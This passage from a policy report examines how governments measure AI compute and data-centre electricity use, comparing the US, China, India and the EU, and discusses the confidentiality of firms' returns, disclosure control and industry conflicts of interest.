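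Even then, the survey would leave out accelerators in data centres below 1 MW and, because it would count by territory, those that American companies own abroad.

### Separating AI, training and inference

The senators' request for separate figures on AI servers has support outside Congress. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on Congress to direct EIA to set up a standardised, mandatory reporting framework with figures broken down within each facility. The group argues that without reliable data, grid operators have to plan conservatively, which raises consumers' costs.

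ARI supports its case with published estimates of the electricity needed for one query to a language model, which vary more than twelvefold, from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. But facility data would not resolve this difference without the share of the electricity that went to inference and the number of queries. If a data centre used 1,000 megawatt-hours for inference and answered a billion queries, each took one watt-hour on average. Operators could provide the inference share only with some effort, and they have strong commercial reasons not to publish the number of queries.

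A better argument is that electricity companies need to know how an AI data centre's power demand varies, as well as how much power it uses. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and pause together, so demand can rise and fall sharply within seconds. A developer can sometimes stop a run when electricity is short and resume it later from a saved copy. Demand from inference depends on when people use the service, and interrupting it cuts them off. A 100 MW data centre used for training could therefore need quite different arrangements with the grid from one of the same size used for inference.

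The split would show policymakers whether a country's machines were mostly training new models or running existing ones. A government that saw only the total could not tell whether growth came from companies racing to train larger models or from ordinary businesses using chatbots.

Separating AI servers' electricity use from that of other servers is much easier than dividing it between training and inference. A data centre operator can usually identify AI servers by their hardware model, and many operators already meter electricity by rack. The second task requires knowing what the software was doing. A company that trains and runs its own models can work this out from its job scheduling system. A cloud provider can sometimes infer it from a customer's pattern of use. A colocation operator generally cannot tell. Some work fits neither category well, such as running a model millions of times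 to generate training examples for the next one.

A sensible survey would therefore require every respondent to report the electricity used by its servers with accelerators, and ask only companies that run their own models to split that figure between training and inference. Since a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, this smaller group would still account for a large share of the total. EIA would also have to define "training" and "inference" on the form, or one company would count generating training examples with a model as training and another would count it as inference.

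Data centre operators have so far had little to respond to because EIA has not published its questions. The comment period is the first formal opportunity for operators to object to a national survey and for researchers to ask for a count of accelerators. Some companies have already accepted that their electricity use is a public concern. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge with the White House to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their new demand. Senator Warren's office used the pledge to argue for mandatory reporting, since nobody can check whether a company has covered its new demand without knowing how large that demand is.

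### Asking the electricity companies

The government could also get some of this information without the data centres' cooperation, because utilities have to measure electricity to bill for it. On 1 December 2026, Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about speeding up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. According to 商傳媒, the bill also requires EIA to change Form 861, its compulsory annual questionnaire for utilities, to cover sites with computing loads. On 2 December, Patel (2026) reported in *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* that the bill was on its way to the president.

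Form 861 would be a valuable check on the new survey. If utilities reported 10,000 MW of computing load in a state and data centres reported 6,000 MW, EIA would know roughly how much was missing and could look for the sites responsible. It would also have the beginnings of a register, which the European scheme lacks.

However, utilities measure only the electricity they deliver. A data centre that takes 100 MW from the grid and produces another 150 MW with its own gas turbines would appear on Form 861 as a 100 MW site. Many new AI data centres have their own generators because a grid connection takes years. EIA asked operators about on-site generation in the pilots. If the national survey keeps the question, their answers could fill this gap.

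Grid regulators are also collecting information on the largest sites. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan that requires utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. A site of that size could house more than 30,000 H100-class chips. The register would include steelworks and other factories, but an agency could easily remove them.

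An earlier bill, the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, would work through pollution law. It would give EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency authority to collect figures on data centres' annual electricity consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The Senate referred the bill to a committee. If Warren and Hawley are right about the 1974 law, EIA can already collect those figures.

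## How China and India count computing capacity

China's government publishes a national total for AI computing speed, which neither the United States nor the European Union does. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) says the United States lacks a total because private companies own most of the equipment and measure it by different standards. Chinese companies also own a lot of equipment, but the state orders them to report it. India's government instead invites companies to offer GPUs at agreed prices, and their bids provide a count of those GPUs.

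### What the Chinese totals measure

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) counted 2,185 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) of "intelligent computing" at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Intelligent computing runs on GPUs and other accelerators, while general computing runs on ordinary server processors. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) adds these two and supercomputing into a national total. At the end of 2024 that total was 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 were intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

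Much of the reported 24-fold growth in intelligent computing over the next eighteen months is almost certainly due to a change in numerical precision. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the ministry, put intelligent computing at 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 and specified 16-bit precision, in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centres. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives yearly growth of 177% to June 2026, which matches the increase from 788 to 2,185 EFLOPS. The latest figure must therefore also use 16-bit precision.

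The figure of 90 EFLOPS probably assumes 32-bit precision, which CAICT used in its earlier work. Nvidia rates the A100 16 times as high at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit precision. An outside estimate by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur supports this explanation. They put China's intelligent computing at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024, the journalist Gu Yekai reported. That is eight times the ministry's figure for the same year, but close to CAICT's 16-bit figure six months later.

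| Date | Figure from | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | MIIT | 90 | Probably 32-bit |
| 2024 | IDC and Inspur | 725 | 16-bit |
| June 2025 | CAICT | 788 | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 16-bit, judging by the growth rate |

Totals measured at different precisions can't be meaningfully added together. Adding the 190 EFLOPS of older computing to the new 2,185 would give intelligent computing a 92% share, compared with 32% at the end of 2024, but wouldn't show how much of that change was real.

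CAICT's report appears to mix precisions. It gives the national figure as 788 EFLOPS and the figure for China's eight national computing hubs as 215.5 EFLOPS, 80.8% of it intelligent. This would mean the hubs had about 22% of the country's intelligent computing in early 2025. A year later they had more than 80%, according to official data reported by CGTN (2026). The hubs can hardly have grown that fast, so the 215.5 EFLOPS is probably at the older precision.

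Targets have the same problem. The 2023 plan set a target of 300 EFLOPS for all kinds of computing by 2025, and the ministry now wants 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030. If the new target is measured at 16-bit precision, capacity must grow about 40% a year from June 2026 to meet it, far slower than the past year's 177%.

At the H100's 16-bit rating, 2,185 EFLOPS equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the world in May 2026, although Epoch AI uses 8-bit ratings. The official series is at least plausible. CAICT cites an IDC figure of more than 2.7 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2024. To supply 788 EFLOPS on their own, those cards would need to average 292 trillion operations per second, slightly less than an A100. Including cards from earlier years would lower the average needed.

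### Counting from shipments

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) explains how the institute first calculated national totals. For each of the last six years, it multiplied the number of accelerators shipped by the average speed of that year's chips, then added up the results. It did the same for ordinary servers. It took supercomputer figures from the Top500, from a Chinese ranking and from manufacturers. It then converted the AI and supercomputing figures to 32-bit precision so that it could add all three categories. For 2020, this gave 77 EFLOPS of general computing, 56 of intelligent (AI) computing and 2 of supercomputing, or 135 in total. The count excluded personal computers and phones, as well as all equipment in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

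Companies' sales therefore determined most of the total, although CAICT got the shipment figures from the research firms IDC and Gartner. The method assumes that every chip works for six years and never crosses a border after delivery. It can also miss chips that their designers never sell, such as Google's TPUs, which might not appear in shipment data. This may help explain why the white paper gives China 52% of the world's intelligent computing in 2020 and the United States only 19%. CAICT's 2024 blue book still used the six-year method for its world totals.

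### The census and the monitoring platform

China also collects figures directly from operators. In January 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) passed on an MIIT order to register every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks (2.5 kW each) in the "China Computing Power Platform". That threshold equals 250 kW, which is half the European Union's and enough to power about 180 H100-class chips. Companies had one week to update their entries.

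Three national bodies, including MIIT, ordered a broader census that spring. Shanghai's census notice went to telecom operators, cloud companies and firms that run computing infrastructure. It covered sites built, under construction or planned as of midnight on 31 March 2025, with questions on computing capacity, investment, rack use, energy efficiency, the number of chips and the share of them made in China. Neither the European reporting scheme nor the American survey proposal is known to include a chip count.

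The notice makes companies primarily responsible for the accuracy of their data and, in principle, forbids changes after submission. The commission promised to trace errors and hold companies to account, and banned them from leaking or selling the figures. Companies had to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB drive by 22 April, five days after the date on the notice. A firm with a good inventory could meet that deadline, but a colocation operator would struggle to collect its customers' chip counts in time.

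A third source is a national monitoring and dispatch platform, which had connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS (73%) by the end of March 2026, according to CGTN. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, on the obscure site 0dev, reports 2,450 EFLOPS in July, with 1,450 connected, and attributes these figures to the National Data Administration. If they are right, the connected share fell to 59% because new capacity came online much faster than the platform could connect it. The July total is also 12% above MIIT's for the end of June, a large increase for one month, so the two agencies may count different facilities.

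China's next step is to give computing resources standard identifiers. MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for connecting computing centres, calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026 that share identifiers for public computing resources. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) says that an identifier encodes a resource's location, specification and network path. Telecom operators would connect scattered machines through their networks, and cloud companies would open their capacity to the shared system. Unique identifiers could help prevent double counting, but only for capacity that owners offer to others, so the census would still have to cover companies' private training clusters.

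### Idle capacity, double counting and local ambition

Xinhua reports that 71.4% of computing facilities across China were in use in June 2026. An official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines data centre utilisation as racks in use divided by total racks. If MIIT uses that definition, a rack full of idle GPUs counts as used. The figure therefore probably does not mean that chips were busy 71.4% of the time.

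CAICT acknowledges that use of AI computing centres varies widely and that those led by local governments or state-owned companies need to deliver more value. It also criticises the emphasis on construction over operation. The criticism is credible because CAICT works for the ministry that promotes the centres, but it does not estimate how many chips are idle. Its examples are mostly successes, such as a centre in Ningbo with use above 80%.

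Other companies cannot get enough chips. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had long been short of computing capacity. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned, which the company blamed on limited GPU supplies. Some computing centres can be idle while companies are short of capacity because the centres are not interchangeable. CAICT considers a centre of about 0.1 EFLOPS adequate for adapting small models, whereas training the largest models requires clusters of ten thousand or more chips.

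City figures give the clearest evidence of possible double counting. CAICT reports that Wuxi's computing platform combines 3,555 PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS), of which 524 are outside the city. Shanghai's platform includes capacity in Xinjiang and Hunan. If those places also count these machines in their own totals, adding up local figures will count them twice. Shenzhen's figure of more than 62 EFLOPS includes sites still under construction. This doesn't prove that the national total has the same faults. The Shanghai census asked only about facilities built in the city, which is the right rule for avoiding duplicates. Its form covered both existing and unfinished sites, so officials should be able to separate them.

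Local governments have reasons to report high computing capacity. Lian (2026) writes that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 EFLOPS and ranks first in a national index of green computing. The city wants to become a "world computing valley" and budgets 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including 50 million for computing vouchers. A city that competes on such rankings benefits from announcing capacity early and counting it generously, though there is no evidence that Hohhot's figure is false.

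National policy also creates an incentive to overstate use. The 2023 plan calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space is occupied. An area at 45% could avoid that scrutiny by reporting 51%, or by filling racks with machines that nobody needs.

### India's count through procurement

The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees, pays companies to make GPUs available to start-ups, researchers and other applicants at subsidised rates. Companies bid a price per GPU-hour, and after three rounds the lowest bids averaged about 115 rupees, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

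In the first round, the Indian government approved ten companies to buy and supply 18,693 GPUs. Nvidia chips made up 77% of these, with 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. The rest included AMD's MI300X and MI325. By the end of 2025, ministers were citing a cumulative total of more than 38,000 GPUs. The government is now seeking another 10,000, which should not be counted in the total until companies have won the contracts.

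Business Standard counts 14 successful bidders, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta, CtrlS, E2E Networks and NxtGen. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported 15 approved providers in July. The providers' chips and accelerators come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

These totals count the GPUs that companies have agreed to supply. Fewer may be installed on a given day, because the first-round winners still had to buy theirs. Use appears to be much lower. By July 2026 the programme had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI. The first round's 18,693 GPUs could supply that many hours in 21 days. Approved hours may differ from hours used, and providers may also have had commercial customers, but a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

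The government has responded by letting providers sell capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the new round it also plans to buy five years of time on the GPUs in advance. For 10,000 GPUs running continuously, that would be 438 million GPU-hours, or 47 times what the programme had approved by July. At the average price from earlier rounds, this time would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's budget. The purchase would guarantee providers an income even if no one ran a model on the GPUs.

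Much of India's capacity lies outside this count:

- **Public supercomputers:** the National Supercomputing Mission had 40 machines with a combined 68 PFLOPS in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).
- **State schemes:** Gujarat runs its own GPU service for government departments, institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).
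- **Private clusters and commercial clouds:** Yotta plans 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026). That single project would have five times as many GPUs as the programme's first round.

### Orders and contracts

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Registered centres above 250 kW, with a wider census of operators | GPUs that companies offer to the programme |
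| Firms' reason to report | A government order, with responsibility for errors | Access to subsidised customers and government purchases |
| What officials can check | Census returns against the monitoring platform | Deliveries and hours of use against contracts |
| What outsiders can check | Mostly totals, with no chip counts by site | Some chip types and numbers, prices and approved hours |

China's approach is far better suited to measuring a whole country because companies must report whether or not they want government business. Its weakness is that the public sees only a single figure in EFLOPS. Publishing the number of chips by model would remove the doubt about numerical precision and add little work for companies, because the census already collects chip counts.

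India's count is easier to verify because the government is a customer. It can ask a provider for 1,000 H100s and see whether they work. But the count grows when the government holds another bidding round, and it leaves out companies that find the terms unattractive. India could keep the detail and widen the coverage by requiring every large data centre to report the chip types and quantities that bidders already list.

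## Keeping firms' capacity figures confidential

Companies that tell a government how many chips they have, or how much electricity the chips use, usually want the figures kept confidential. Governments usually publish only totals, but they differ on how strictly the law should protect individual returns. Firms may answer more honestly if they trust that their returns will stay secret, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the totals, because they cannot check the returns behind them.

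### What rivals and attackers could learn

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, objected to a proposal to put each data centre's total energy consumption on a public label. It argued that the total shows how large an operation is and could let competitors work out the operation's computing capacity and customer base.

It made a similar objection to water totals. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of electricity that its computing equipment consumes. Anyone who has both the total and the ratio can therefore calculate the electricity:

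IT energy = total water consumption ÷ WUE

Suppose a site uses 90 million litres of water a year, at 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour used by its computing equipment. The equipment then uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 11.4 MW, which is enough to run about 8,000 H100-class chips at full power all year.

The arithmetic is sound, and researchers use much the same method to estimate national capacity. Energy figures are both useful and sensitive because they can reveal capacity. Their value to a rival depends on the site. At a mixed site, the rival would still have to guess the AI share. At a campus built for AI, the rival may already have a rough figure from satellite images. A rival would probably learn the most about buildings that are hard to assess by satellite, such as Amazon's standard ones.

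DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that competitors could use the number of racks at a site to work out a cloud provider's hardware and services, especially if they also had the other indicators. This is plausible. A rack count alone reveals little, but dividing installed power by the number of racks gives the power per rack, and a very high result suggests AI servers.

Microsoft also argued, in a submission quoted in Landmark Chambers' blog post *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, that rivals could use electricity and traffic figures to see which local markets were busiest, and so where to invest. It said attackers could use a site's bandwidth to judge how much traffic would overwhelm it, and energy figures to pick out important targets, including discreet sites that hold government data. Landmark Chambers is a set of London barristers.

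The security argument is strong for bandwidth, because outsiders cannot see a site's network capacity, but the EU's 2026 draft revision would delete the traffic indicators anyway. The argument is weak for annual electricity use, because a large building with its own substation is hard to hide. Secret government sites need protection, and the Energy Efficiency Directive already exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection. Microsoft complained that it was unclear who decides which sites qualify. A clear procedure would solve that problem without keeping every other data centre's figures confidential.

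The European Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public, according to sources close to the matter cited by Schmidt and Joyner (2026) in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*. This is a good argument for secrecy in voluntary schemes. The cloud provider that gave the OECD its spending percentages, for example, refused to be named.

The argument is weaker where the law requires companies to report, since a government can penalise those that don't. The EU's first reporting round had a poor response even though the confidentiality clause was already in force. The response might have been even lower without it, but confidentiality could not solve the administrative problems.

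### The case for public access

People who live near a data centre share its electricity grid and often its water supply, and a national total doesn't help them judge the data centre's effect on either. The European Commission's *First phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (2023), the first draft of the reporting rules, explains that the directive obliges member states to make operators publish information about their data centres' energy performance. The directive exempts trade secrets and other confidential business information, and the two sides disagree about how much that exemption covers.

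Access to individual returns would also improve the statistics. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Commission's totals for 2025 as 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. It also reports increases of 26% in electricity and 52% in water, based on incomplete data. Outsiders cannot tell from the totals whether data centres used more or whether more of them reported. A researcher with the individual returns could compare only the sites that reported in both years, and could check whether a few implausible entries explain France's doubtful total for installed power.

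Alex de Vries-Gao, who estimates AI's environmental footprint at VU Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that researchers have to "bend over backward to come up with any numbers".

However, publication could make some returns less accurate, because an operator that expects neighbours and competitors to read its figures has more reason to understate them. The Commission would need to audit returns or compare them with electricity bills, which it should do in any case.

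### How the EU clause became law

The Commission's draft of 11 December 2023 called for publishing firms' figures only as totals for each member state and for the EU. But it had no special rule for requests to see individual records. EU law gives people a right to request official documents and environmental information, so a journalist or competitor might have obtained a site's figures that way.

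On 15 January 2024, the last day of the public consultation, DIGITALEUROPE proposed a new paragraph that would make the records confidential. Microsoft proposed the same wording. Article 5(5) of the regulation that the Commission adopted on 14 March contains nearly the same text.

| | Commission draft, December 2023 | DIGITALEUROPE's proposal, January 2024 | Adopted regulation, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
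| Public data | National and EU totals | National and EU totals | National and EU totals |
| Individual sites' reports | No confidentiality clause | Confidential | Confidential |
| Requests for access | No special rule | Reports count as commercially confidential | Reports count as commercially confidential |
| Sustainability indicators calculated for each site | No confidentiality clause | Confidential | Not named in the clause |
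| Deletion of records | None required | Within two years | None required |

The rejected deletion proposal would have left the Commission without the original records it needs to correct an old total or follow the same data centres over several years.

The Commission could have adopted a narrower clause. According to DIGITALEUROPE, a draft technical report for the Commission recommended in June 2023 that data on storage, processing and traffic should not be public. The association asked for similar guidance, in addition to its broader clause. If the Commission had protected only those figures, people could still have asked for a site's total electricity and water use.

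The Commission then pressed national governments to apply the clause. Schmidt and Joyner report that in early 2025 a senior official reminded the governments by email that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all information on individual data centres. For *Data Centre Silence* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reporters requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. They say they met a "wall of silence".

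### The legal objections and the replies

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that the EU joined in 2005. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considered the clause a clear violation. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that officials should decide case by case which information deserves protection.

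Earlier rulings support Irion's argument. The convention allows authorities to withhold information to protect legitimate commercial interests, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Landmark Chambers cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh these interests in each case. Legislation can set criteria for this weighing but cannot replace it. The convention's Compliance Committee took a similar view of Slovakia, whose nuclear authority had declared whole categories of information confidential.

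Article 5(5) looks vulnerable on this point because it states that information on individual sites "shall be considered confidential", which seems to leave officials nothing to weigh. Landmark Chambers also points out that the Commission did not rely on the convention's exception for public security. Microsoft's warnings about attackers are therefore little help in defending the clause as written.

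The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. That is only partly right, because the draft limited what the Commission would publish but did not classify the underlying records as confidential. An unnamed EU official added that the Commission had received many comments and had adopted a text reflecting them. Landmark Chambers notes in the Commission's defence that it consulted widely and did not adopt other changes that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had requested.

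Microsoft said that it supports greater transparency and was taking further steps towards openness "while protecting confidential business information". DIGITALEUROPE did not reply.

On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, to remove the clause. Pollet (2026) calls them a "Greens-heavy coalition" in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*. They argued that the public needed the information all the more because the Commission wanted to triple data centre capacity. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that the members also faulted the 2025 email for failing to balance business confidentiality against the public interest.

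The Commission was revising the reporting rules at the time, but had signalled that it would largely keep the clause. In *Copy, paste, govern*, AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that helped research the clause's origins, also found it mostly unchanged in the 2026 draft. The group adds that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have cited the EU rules in lobbying for similar secrecy in Germany.

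The rating labels that the Commission adopted in September 2026 would disclose some information about individual sites, as grades from A to G. But Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the labels use efficiency ratios instead of actual consumption. A data centre that doubled in size at the same efficiency could keep the same grades while using twice as much electricity and water.

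Lighthouse Reports filed its complaint with the committee at the end of September. According to Stanciuc, the committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. On 6 November, *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) mentioned the filing but no decision. Admitting the complaint would only commit the committee to examining it. The committee cannot strike down an EU regulation, but a finding against the clause would put pressure on the Commission to change it.

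### When a total reveals one firm's figure

Publishing only totals does not always protect individual firms. If a country has only one reporting data centre, as four EU countries did in the first round, the national total is that site's figure. If a country has two firms, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. With more firms, subtraction gives only an estimate of another firm's figure, but it may be very close if the remaining firms are small.

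Statistical offices use disclosure control to prevent this. One common test, the p% rule, is to suppress a total if what remains after removing the two largest firms is less than p% of the largest firm's figure. If T is the total, x₁ the largest firm's figure and x₂ the second largest's, the office suppresses the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Suppose four firms in a country have 60,000, 30,000, 3,000 and 2,000 accelerators, for a total of 95,000. Removing the two largest firms leaves 5,000. At p = 10, the threshold is 10% of the largest firm's 60,000, or 6,000. Because 5,000 is below that threshold, the office must suppress the total.

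If the office published the total, the second-largest firm could subtract its own 30,000 chips and estimate that the largest had 65,000, which would be only about 8% too high. The rule uses the second-largest firm's estimate because that firm can subtract more than any other competitor, which leaves the smallest error. A simpler rule that required at least three firms would have allowed publication.

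A rival could not usually get such precise information from satellite estimates. An estimate with Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, could put the largest firm's total between about 43,000 and 84,000 chips. The companies' concern about totals is therefore reasonable, even when outsiders already know roughly how large a site is.

The value of p is a policy choice. At p = 8, the threshold in the example would be 4,800 and the office could publish the total. A lower p lets the office publish more figures, but allows rivals to make closer estimates.

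AI compute figures are especially likely to fail the test because a few companies own most of the capacity. Withholding one figure may not be enough. If an office withholds the 95,000 but publishes a total of 200,000 for a three-country region and figures of 70,000 and 35,000 for the other two countries, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction. The office would have to withhold at least one more number.

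### Ways to publish more without exposing firms

An office could combine countries or provinces into broader regions. Adding a neighbour whose chips belong to several other firms would better hide the largest firm's figure, but the big cloud providers operate in many countries. Suppose the neighbour has 44,000 chips, of which the same largest firm owns 40,000 and small firms own the rest. The largest firm now has 100,000 chips, the second still has 30,000, and the others have 9,000. That is less than 10% of 100,000, so the combined total still fails. Even when combining countries works, it removes the national figure the exercise was meant to produce, so the method is better suited to provinces within a country.

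Publishing a range still gives a national figure, but a less detailed one. If the office published "50,000 to 100,000", the second-largest firm could infer only that the other three together had between 20,000 and 70,000 chips. A minister would still learn roughly how much capacity the country had. But the published range would stay the same if the total grew from 51,000 to 99,000, so ranges are poor for tracking a market that changes this quickly. The office must also avoid publishing other figures, such as an exact growth rate, that readers could use to narrow the range.

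With delayed release, the office publishes the exact total after it has lost most of its commercial value. This suits AI compute fairly well because companies' stocks of chips grow quickly. A two-year-old count would reveal little about a company's current plans but would still help researchers check their estimates. However, it would be too old for planning next year's electricity supply. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to delete records within two years would have prevented such a release for individual sites.

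Secure access lets approved researchers use the individual records in a controlled computer system. They cannot take the records away, and staff check their results before releasing them. This remedy is the best for finding errors, because researchers can compare each site's power, energy and equipment. It helps residents much less, because they would still depend on somebody else to study their local data centre. The EU would probably have to change its rules to allow secure access, because Article 5 permits the reuse of only aggregated data for European statistics.

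Governments can also ask the dominant firms for permission to publish. In the four-firm example, consent from the company with 60,000 chips would remove the main obstacle to publication. Companies sometimes release such figures when it suits them, as Amazon did with its total of Trainium2 chips. But an office cannot rely on their agreement every year, and a series with gaps would be hard to use.

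In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress first passed in 2002, applies when a federal agency collects information under a promise to use it only for statistics. The agency may not use an identifiable company's answers for regulation or law enforcement, and may not disclose them for other purposes without the company's informed consent. An employee who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to five years. Approved outside researchers can work with the records if they accept the same restrictions.

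A company could report its accelerators under this law without fear that the agency would pass its answers to export-control investigators. The EU clause offers no such protection, because the Commission uses operators' reports to rate their data centres and is considering minimum standards for those centres. The American restriction should encourage more honest answers, particularly from firms that distrust the government, but it also limits how the government can use them. If a survey such as the planned Form EIA-872 had this protection, officials could use its results to track national electricity use, but they could not use one company's return to check whether it had kept a promise about its power supply. For that, they would need a separate reporting duty with different rules on who may see the answers.

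## Conflicts of interest and how to limit them

Keeping returns confidential removes one reason for a firm to misreport its capacity, the fear that rivals will see the figures. Other reasons remain, because governments use compute figures to decide what to buy, whom to subsidise and whom to regulate. A company that supplies or helps define those figures may gain from a higher or lower figure, depending on its business, and the same company can have reasons to want both.

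### Who gains from a high or a low figure

| Party | Possible gain from a high figure for existing capacity | Possible gain from a low one |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Investors see strong sales | Governments conclude that they need more chips |
| Cloud provider | More customers and subsidies | Less regulation, and less attention from rivals and neighbours |
| Foundry | Very little | Its customers' orders stay private |
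| Government | Prestige, and a target met | A stronger case for a larger budget |

A motive to influence the measurement does not prove misconduct. Chip designers have such a motive because any government that decides it is short of compute is a potential customer. Their motive is also the easiest to put a figure on. Deloitte reports that Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of AI chips in 2025 for "sovereign" data centres, which countries build to have AI compute of their own. That was twice the previous year's figure. Deloitte predicted that commitments to sovereign compute would exceed $100 billion in 2026.

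A publicly listed chip designer can't easily understate its sales to make a shortage look worse, because auditors check its revenue and misleading investors is illegal. It could more easily skew its advice to governments on how much compute they need, because no auditor checks those estimates.

Cloud providers have the most mixed motives. A provider gains by reporting many chips when it seeks a subsidy and few when an energy regulator asks. Where the law lets the subsidy agency and the energy regulator share these reports, comparing them is a check that takes little effort.

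Companies' documented conduct consists mostly of lobbying and withholding information. TSMC kept customers' names out of its reply to the 2021 US questionnaire, and most of the wording of the EU secrecy clause came from industry submissions. There is no evidence that companies falsified any figures in either case.

Governments' own interests matter because officials check the reported figures. China's industry ministry both promotes computing centres and counts them. An official whose department has promised a large total has little reason to search hard for inflated figures.

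### When influence becomes capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that industry did not cause and good policies that a company argued for.

The same test applies to statistics. SERT, the server efficiency test, leaves out accelerators, which harms any attempt to count AI compute, but there is no sign that a company wanted the omission. The OECD's Nvidia-led group left public clouds out of its first plan, and no provider is known to have asked for this. The EU secrecy clause comes closest to capture. It is well documented that the clause originated in industry submissions, but people still disagree about whether the secrecy does more harm than good.

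*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and a high concentration of resources. AI compute meets all three. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture. Their view carries some weight because the researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of such models.

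In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing the questions policymakers consider, as a way industry exerts influence. In nine, they mentioned information management. For a national count, setting the agenda means deciding what to count, so a company could affect the result without changing any figures.

### Definitions, thresholds, non-response and figures

The definition of national compute capacity can determine the result of measuring it. Researchers from the University of Oxford (2026) told the British Parliament that the UK hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it to depend on. Britain therefore looks stronger under a definition based on territory than under one based on control. American cloud providers with British data centres would benefit from the territorial definition, while British competitors would benefit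 from one based on ownership. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI), a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, argued in 2026 that no country can be fully sovereign in AI and that seeking complete control of infrastructure could weaken national power. This may well be right, but foreign providers would have reason to welcome the argument whether or not it is.

Companies can also try to raise a threshold or stay below it. A European researcher told Wei and colleagues about industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A hypothetical company with four data centre halls in one business park, each with 450 kW of IT power, would have to report them under EU rules if they counted as a single 1.8 MW site. If they counted as four sites, the company would report nothing, because each is below the 500 kW threshold. The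 planned American energy survey would reportedly close this gap by counting such a campus as one site. An office could also search grid-connection records for implausibly many sites just below the limit.

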